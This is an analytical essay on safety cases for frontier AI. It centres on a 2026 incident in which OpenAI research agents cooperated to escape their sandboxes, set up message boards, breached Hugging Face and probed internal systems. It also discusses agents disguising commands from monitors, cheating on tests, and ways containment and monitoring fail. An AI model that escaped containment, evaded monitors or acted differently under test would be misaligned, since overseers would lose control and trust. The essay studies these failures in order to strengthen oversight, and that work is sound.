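| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Restarted the cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody at OpenAI knew |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own research systems | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

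Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act is more worrying for a safety case. Someone at OpenAI had seen disallowed internet access almost eight weeks before the company stopped the tests, which means much of the delay came after detection.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company revised the monitoring after the incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. An alert also wouldn't have helped if the person who received it had made the same decision as the staff on 27 June. Under a new rule that addresses this more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious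 alert is false.

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it also paused some of its most advanced work that could execute code or reach the internet, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. California later sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

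### A missing threat in July, an open weakness in September

OpenAI's staff designed the network controls partly to prevent an agent from reaching the internet, but they seem not to have considered that a group of agents, in sandboxes meant to be separate, might search for a way out together. Between 4 and 6 July, staff found and repaired one weakness. Within about a day of the restart, the same kinds of agents got out through a different flaw. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

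The main omission in July was therefore a threat. A list of weaknesses could have included the package service, because a diagram of the sandboxes would have shown that they all connected to it. But the service was there to supply software, and it looked like an ordinary feature until someone asked what cooperating agents could do with it. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine flaws into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

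OpenAI's rules also placed fewer requirements on unreleased models. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach High capability, but during development only for those that reach Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models used inside the company only "in some cases". A safety case that followed these documents could easily have lacked a branch for a research model that nobody intended to release.

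The lapse on 20 September was different because OpenAI had already specified the threat but left a weakness open. After July, everyone at the company must have known that an agent might look for a way onto the internet. A configuration mistake still let a research model in training get past OpenAI's network restrictions, and an agent used the resulting limited internet access to query a public chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

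The two kinds of gap can also make each other worse. During the weeks when an earlier message board and route to the internet were open, OpenAI was training the research agents that later set up the July board. It also found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the training runs behind the model went on, and that they were sometimes rewarded for it. Closing the route did not remove what the model had learned while it was open, whereas closing a hole usually ends the problem when the attacker is human. A safety case that records such a repair should also consider whether the developer can keep using the model.

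### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September, eight days after the lapse, OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases in frontier reinforcement learning. The technical part has three headings. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, and The Indian Express describe the practices under each.

| Heading | Main practices | What the claim assumes about the model |
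|---|---|---|
| Alignment training (training the model to act as people intend) | Check tasks by program and by hand, repair those that reward cheating, adjust graders to penalise it, and track whether the model can tell that it is being tested | It behaves in real use as it does in tests |
| Containment | Secure the sandboxes and the systems that host them in several layers, keep red-teaming them and every service the model can reach, and store records so that nobody can alter them | It is no better at escaping than the red team |
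| Monitoring | Catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, alert an on-call person, and pause the run automatically if nobody responds in time | Its reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing |

To protect monitoring, OpenAI recommends that automated graders in alignment training not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader marked the model down for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to leave out the plan and still cheat.

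The proposal also changes who can stop a training run. A colleague who didn't help write the training team's safety case writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in it, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company follows a prepared plan for pausing all affected training. This process resembles the search for defeaters that Barrett and colleagues recommend, but adds the possibility of a veto.

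This is mostly a weakness-organised case. Its headings are kinds of safeguard, and it has no branches for an agent that wants to steal its own weights, sabotage research or cheat on a test. That suits the problem, because an agent's aims are hard to predict. But the argument under each heading still depends on an assumption about what the model can do, and these assumptions could all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognised tests might behave well during alignment checks and also avoid the actions that monitors look for.

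The proposal covers only reinforcement learning runs, not a model's later use by employees or customers. This would have left a large gap in July because, although the warning signs in May came from training, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test after training. Better security for the shared research systems would have helped in both settings, but a safety case for the training run alone wouldn't have required anyone to decide whether the test was safe to start.

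OpenAI treats full safety cases only as an aspiration because, it argues, each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. That is fair, but it also means that the evidence will be least reliable for the most capable models, where it matters most.

Thezvi called the proposal far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the power to stop a run doesn't belong to only one level of management. His best suggestion is to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. This rule could have prompted an inquiry more than two weeks before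 another agent succeeded.

### How the argument shifts between training and release

OpenAI's post of 18 November covers the rest of the model's lifecycle and names four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. All four apply throughout, but OpenAI relies on them to different degrees at different stages.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Frontier models train behind several separate barriers, in an environment with no live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the task stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI also built a system called Control Room into the servers that run the models. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and it doesn't depend on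 each research team adding its own off switch.

Containment loosens once employees start using the model, because they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's code, internal systems and Slack. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring, and watches especially for attempts to bypass restrictions or send out confidential data.

After release, a model has many more users, and OpenAI has to guard against misuse as well as misbehaviour by the model. Its products include filters that block dangerous cyber requests, standing instructions for the model to stay within bounds, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions. After the July incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the products' software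 and instructions. This is encouraging for the products, but these safeguards can't protect tests in which researchers turn them off on purpose.

As the model gains access, more of the argument depends on how the model is inclined to behave, which makes the evidence harder to check. The internal stage looks like the weakest part of the case because the model faces fewer barriers there than in research and probably has more access to sensitive systems than a customer would give it.

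The November post covers all three stages in one account, which also brings it closer than the September proposal to the single case that the York researchers want in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

The people who review these decisions mostly work for the company. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different departments, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations, which executives accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The September proposal would give the committee and auditors access to the safety case for a training run. Of these reviewers, only the committee and any outside auditors have some independence from the executives who want to release the model.

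### When the strongest model is also the tester

The developer again has to make assumptions about the model's ability when showing that containment works. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its new containment. The agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. These results show that the test could find real weaknesses and that OpenAI's engineers had again missed some.

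A red team of current models can support a claim about models of about the same ability, but a training run is meant to produce a more capable one. The September proposal partly deals with this by using copies saved during the run as testers, after a safety analysis, so that the red team improves along with the model. The latest copy is still slightly behind the model it helps to contain, and a sudden jump in ability between two copies would make the test misleading.

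Having many agents makes the test even harder. The 3,000 failed attempts that would support a 0.1% miss rate for a stack of safeguards are far too few for 1,200 agents. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping, there is a 70% chance that at least one will. To get that below 1%, each agent's chance would have to be under about 1 in 120,000, and the developer would need some 360,000 failed attempts to show it. Even that many wouldn't cover cooperating agents unless the red team's agents cooperated too.

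Monitoring has a similar problem. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. They could both be right if the logs accurately recorded the disguised commands. A safety case that relies on unaltered logs should also show that the logged commands do what they appear to do.

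Reading that many logs also takes AI, so the safety case must assume that the AI reviewer is reliable. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong point to one case in which a model reviewing a transcript failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the omission was deliberate. Still, if the monitor is closely related to the model it monitors, the safety case needs evidence that the monitor isn't too lenient.

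According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's leaders proposed in December that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set ability threshold. They would start with evidence that people can still monitor the model. The main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is serious because agents in the July tests could become more likely to join the message board as they did more reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore pose quite different risks.

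### Other developers and outside assessors

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate what "motives" lay behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives. With these findings, a safety case organised by threat model would rely less on guesses about what agents want.

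Anthropic's plans have started more directly from the threat. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its commitment to write an affirmative case that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Google DeepMind planned to have internal councils review its response when a model reached an alert threshold. Both descriptions date from 2025, before the incidents discussed here, and neither shows how well the companies would contain an agent in training.

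OpenAI has given each of its four outside assessors a different task. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these assignments, as ITPro describes them, is a search for forgotten routes out of the sandbox, which were the problem in September.

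Critics say the assessors can't see enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The July incident supports the critics, because a team had noticed the agents' activity in May and on-call staff had seen more in June. An assessor free to talk to them might have learned of the problem before Hugging Face did.

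The investigators of that incident also had limited access. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could study, and could remove non-public information from what they published. The investigators couldn't query the research model. They acknowledge that some of their judgement calls reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI did invite them back twice and gave them more transcripts when they said the first sets were incomplete. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did in the week they studied, but a reviewer can't judge from it how typical that week was.

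## Combining attackers with access paths, and what current rules require

OpenAI's staff overlooked a threat in July 2026 and left a known kind of weakness open in September. A safety case author can guard against both mistakes by drawing a grid, with attackers listed down the side from least to most capable and access paths along the top. Each cell stands for one attacker using one path. The author has to fill each cell with a claim and evidence, or give a reason for leaving it out.

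### A grid for the running example

The assistant has a public interface, enterprise accounts and an internal tool. The grid also needs a column for the weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards. After a first session, the grid might look like this, with six cells filled.

| Attacker | Public interface | Enterprise accounts | Internal tool | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
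| Lone novice | 1. Gives up before getting enough help | Blank | Blank | 2. Left out: can't steal the weights or afford to run them |
| Funded group without specialists | 3. Any jailbreak it buys stops working in time | 4. Fails the identity check | Blank | Blank |
| Employee | Blank | Blank | 5. Claim fails: monitoring is too slow | Blank |
| State intelligence service | Blank | Blank | Blank | 6. Left out: the developer's security isn't built to stop it |

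The evidence for cell 1 is the uplift calculation, including its red team and its survey of attackers' patience. Cell 3 needs another red team with a bigger budget, and records of drills showing how quickly engineers repair a jailbreak. For cell 4, testers could invent a company and try to open an account in its name. This test wouldn't cover a group that steals a real customer's login, so the claim is still incomplete.

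Cell 5 has no acceptable claim yet because, according to the access-path table, reviewers noticed only 20% of suspicious sessions on the internal tool and took a week to act. The author should record the failure and either get the monitoring repaired or restrict the tool until that is done.

The author left out cells 2 and 6 for different reasons. A novice probably can't steal the weights, so cell 2 supports the claim that the deployment is safe. A state might well steal them, and from cell 6 the decision-maker learns only that nobody has dealt with this risk. If the author marked both "out of scope", a reader could easily mistake an accepted danger for an unlikely one.

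Empty cells are also useful because they make omitted attackers hard to overlook. For example, an outsider with an employee's password belongs in the cell where the funded group's row meets the internal tool's column.

When a developer adds a column, it has to ask the same question about every attacker. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave a few vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws, through an access tier for authorised work such as penetration testing. If the developer in the running example opened a similar tier, it would have four new cells to fill, one for each attacker. One would cover a state service posing as a security firm, and another would cover an employee who approves a friend's application.

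The grid doesn't help identify attackers or access paths that nobody has thought of. If a group of cooperating agents or a forgotten trial service is left out, its whole row or column is missing, so there are no empty cells to notice.

### Adding up the cells

Sixteen cells that each look acceptable can still add up to too much risk. In the invented uplift example, the threshold is 0.30 and novices on the guarded interface already account for 0.255. This leaves 0.045 for the other 15 cells, or 0.003 each if divided equally. A developer that tested each cell against the full 0.30 could pass all 16 tests even though the total was far over the threshold.

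Adding the cells can also mislead, because attackers choose their path. The author should therefore look along each row for the worst cell the attacker can reach. Looking down a column is more useful for planning repairs, since improving a path may help against everyone who uses it.

Testing only the strongest attacker on each path saves work, and it can be enough for a claim about the chance of success per attempt, assuming that anything that stops an expert will stop a novice. A claim about expected harm must also account for weaker attackers, because they may be much more numerous. One attempt a year with a 10% chance of success produces 0.1 expected successes a year, whereas a hundred attempts a year with a 0.5% chance each produce 0.5.

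### Attacks that cross several cells

A grid encourages people to assess each cell separately, but an attacker has no reason to stay within one cell. Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers, and reviewers investigate any account with 12 suspicious requests. The attacker asks for 10 answers through a free account and 10 through an enterprise account. Neither account reaches the limit, so the claims in both cells can be true even though the attacker gets all 20 answers.

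Two or more of the four paths can be combined in 11 ways, which would add 44 cells to the grid for four attackers. Adding one claim under the whole grid, that the developer connects related activity on different paths, would be more practical. Testers could check this claim by splitting a project between accounts. But the developer has to recognise that the same person is behind the accounts, and a careful attacker will use different names, devices and payment cards.

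One attacker's success can also help another. Cell 2 is convincing only while the weights stay private. If a state service steals them and somebody posts them online, a novice may be able to buy cheap access to an unguarded copy from a stranger. The author has to reassess cell 2 whenever a claim lower in the weights column fails.

### RAND's grid for stolen weights

The fullest precedent covers only that column. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 "attack vectors", or ways an attacker might get hold of a model's weights. These include using a stolen password, getting in through a supplier's software and bribing an employee.

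They also sort attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" and define five security levels (SLs) to match.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
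| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues estimate how feasible each of the 38 vectors is for each class of attacker, making 190 judgements in all. They then suggest security measures that would roughly achieve each level. A security level therefore covers a whole row of the grid, so a developer that claims SL3 is claiming that a syndicate or an insider would probably fail whichever vector they tried.

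One neglected path can make such a claim false. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI on protecting data centres, says that researchers sometimes still have weights on their own laptops, although this is becoming less common. A syndicate that could steal one of those laptops would not need to attack the data centre.

A single cell can also contain a large number of flaws. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic said around the start of December 2026 that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Spread over 38 vectors, that would be about 470 each. The figure doesn't show how many remain. Anthropic has also moved its most sensitive models to highly restricted computing clusters, which may be an easier basis for a safety argument because an attacker has fewer ways to reach the weights.

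Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't stop a novice from jailbreaking the public interface, the path FAR.AI's minimal standard covers. The RAND levels also don't determine how secure a particular model should be. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the method to a company's technical secrets, describes its framework as conditional. It helps an organisation that has already chosen an attacker work out what it would take to stop that attacker.

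The extension also shows how much the columns depend on what the developer wants to protect. It lists 44 vectors in nine categories, because a secret can leave the company in ways that no network log would record, such as a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

Other groups have begun to turn the levels into more detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at the top level, meant to secure an AI data centre against top-priority state operations without making it too slow to work in.

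### When the thief and the user are different people

Developers mostly use RAND's levels to set a target for each dangerous capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the goals behind the levels rather than RAND's specific lists of measures. Google points out that RAND itself calls these lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Following the goals is reasonable in a field that changes quickly, but it makes a company's claim to meet a level harder to check. An outsider could compare the company's security with a list of measures, but judging whether it meets the same goals in another way would require wide access.

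Google also defines a "Security Level 2+", which starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The extra measures may include background checks, a team that investigates insider risk, and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour.

It recommends this level for models that could help people with low to medium resources make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reason it gives is that these people would gain the most from the model but are unlikely to be able to steal it at the level of RAND's third class.

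Google's argument is sound for a thief who wants to use the weights, but it doesn't cover one who passes them on. Google recognises that a leak could be highly damaging, and its extra measures should make theft by a criminal group harder. A state could still steal the weights and then lose control of them. A safety case that relied on Google's argument would need another claim about what happens after someone with no interest in making the weapon steals the weights.

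### Functions and stages of development

A grid of attackers and access paths does not show who does which safety work, or when. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) describes three approaches. The threat-based approach catalogues the techniques attackers use, as the MITRE ATT&CK database does for ordinary computer attacks. The functional approach lists the activities an organisation has to carry out, such as detecting and responding to attacks. The lifecycle approach assigns safety work to each stage of a model's development.

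They recommend that developers start with the functional approach, because detailed guidance for it already exists, and prepare the other two for later use.

The functional approach would have revealed a problem in July that the grid would not. OpenAI's staff detected agents scanning the research network two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but let the test continue. A grid cell that recorded only a detection rate would have shown no problem. The safety case's author can avoid this by stating in each cell who receives an alert and what they must do about it.

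Filling in the 16-cell grid separately for research, internal use and public release would triple it to 48 cells. Some would be easy to fill in, since there is no public interface during training. But copying the rest from one stage to the next would be a mistake, because employees may use the model for months with safeguards that differ from the public's.

### Which attackers the rules name

Four documents show how far current rules impose either structure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. The other three are the developers' own:

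- Anthropic has followed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 8 July 2026.
- Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is older. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a replacement was on the way.

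Under the EU code, a developer has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also consider how capable its models are now and will soon be. This is somewhat like the design basis threat in nuclear security, except that the developer chooses the attackers itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to setting out rows. It recommends what every leading developer should be able to argue as models become more dangerous:

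1. If a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, the argument has to cover individuals and relatively small teams.
2. If it could stand in for the scarce experts needed to design a new one, the argument has to cover well-resourced teams, which probably requires security around RAND's SL4.
3. If it could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the argument has to cover top-tier states, malicious employees and the model itself.

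Anthropic even wants the insider argument to cover the company's chief executive.

OpenAI's framework also defines its biology capability thresholds by the type of attacker a model could help. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, and the Critical threshold if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat.

OpenAI's and Google's cyber thresholds, by contrast, do not specify an attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Google's threshold for cyberattacks specifies the amount of help and harm. Leaving out the attacker makes sense because a user's skill matters less when the model does the work itself. But whoever writes a safety case still has to decide who might be giving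 the instructions, because identity checks may stop an amateur but not a state.

### What the rules require of access paths and monitoring

None of the four documents gives developers a full list of access paths to work through. Anthropic's policy again comes closest. Its recommendations repeatedly pair attackers with two routes, "usage of product surfaces" and "theft of model weights". For models that could automate AI research, they add internal tools "that are less restricted than product surfaces". Cell 5 of the running example has this problem of less restricted internal tools.

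Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses a similar combination for misaligned models. It starts from a threat model, but some of its mitigation claims separate harm that begins with internal use from harm that begins with external use. An appendix describes Anthropic's internal monitoring, which includes reviewing activity afterwards and blocking actions as they happen.

For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also plans an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. These logs could help with attacks that cross several internal paths, but they wouldn't connect a free account with an enterprise one.

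The EU code divides its security measures partly by access path. Developers must protect model weights wherever they store, move or use them, and secure the interfaces through which people and programs reach unreleased models. They must also guard against insiders and monitor their models after release.

Google applies security measures to the weights and a separate set of safeguards to the ways people use the model. These safeguards may include monitoring, identity checks and patches for jailbreaks. Google may update a safety case based on monitoring after release, and any material update goes to its internal reviewers.

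OpenAI's framework sorts its protections against malicious users by whether they aim to keep users from getting dangerous help, catch them through monitoring before they do too much harm, or limit access to trustworthy people. Each aim could be a claim in a safety case, but the developer would still have to show that the claim holds on every access path. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Someone writing a safety case would want to know which settings were missing. Computing demands may partly explain the gaps. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed.

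| Document | Attackers | Access paths and monitoring | What the developer has to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, July 2025 | The developer names them, including insiders and outsiders not working for a state | Protect the weights and internal interfaces, and monitor after release | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, and when that would stop being true |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | From small teams to top-tier states, depending on the model | Products, stolen weights and, at the highest threshold, internal tools | The remaining risk from each threat model, and whether the benefits justify it |
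| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Novices and experts in biology; no particular attacker for cyber | Refusals, monitoring of use, access for trusted users, security | That safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | People with low to medium resources for weapons; no particular attacker for cyber | Security for the weights, safeguards for external use, monitoring after release | That the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |

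All four start with dangerous capabilities or broad kinds of risk, then cover attackers, and finally access paths. A developer could follow any of them carefully without keeping the inventory that a safety case organised around deployment weaknesses needs.

### Cells the rules let developers leave empty

Google concludes that its "baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough for now to address the risk that employees will misuse its models. It requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment but not for internal use. In the running example, cell 5 would then contain an argument about the kind of people the company employs, and nobody would have to measure how often reviewers notice misuse. Background checks don't stop an outsider who has stolen a password. Google does require more for models that might undermine human control, and its assessments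 of those models include high-risk internal uses.

It also acknowledges that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but recommends only Security Level 2+ for it. It argues that society can adapt and defend itself with AI, so stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. An empty cell in the grid should come with a reason, and this one does. But the reason may be wrong, because hospitals and small utilities often take months to install updates, while a thief could use the model at once.

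Anthropic's record of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows another explicit gap. In May 2025, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so it may still have no firm commitment to stop an employee with real security skills.

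Version 3.4 includes the full set of attackers in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. In a separate column, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its competitors decide. For the simpler weapons, it expects to meet the recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. For new types of weapon, it plans to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and share warnings with policymakers, but it doesn't promise SL4. Anthropic explains that a company that paused alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace. This is a serious argument about competition, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe from theft.

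Google's framework depends more directly on what competitors do. Google can treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, and can count safeguards as more acceptable when an equally capable public model has weaker ones. This has the same drawback as measuring uplift against other companies' products, since each company can point to the others' weaknesses. Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point. It requires the company to report the absolute risk from its models and to get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision.

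OpenAI's rules leave more of the standard unstated. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises version 2 for its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complains that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company has to be that they work. "Sufficiently minimize" could mean a 1% or a 20% chance of failure, and a developer would need very different evidence for each.

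Internal use gets even less attention in the documents companies write for regulators. OpenAI (2026) introduces the company's Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the EU code and California's law, and says that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one critic, Nathan Calvin, claims that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the internal column depends on policies that a company can rewrite whenever it likes.

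Someone also has to check the cells that developers do fill. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new security level but finds the governance section thin. It says Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only if the Trust asks for a review, or if a risk report both covers models above its threshold for automating AI research and omits information a reader would need. It can also do so voluntarily.

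Whether a safety case is required also depends on a judgement that is getting harder to make. Google requires a safety case once a model has reached a critical capability level. For Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, Google's assessment couldn't rule out that the model had crossed several thresholds, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. A model that might have crossed a threshold has not clearly "reached" it, so a company could decide it doesn't need a safety case yet. But an inability argument has already failed by then, so the developer should start filling in the grid.
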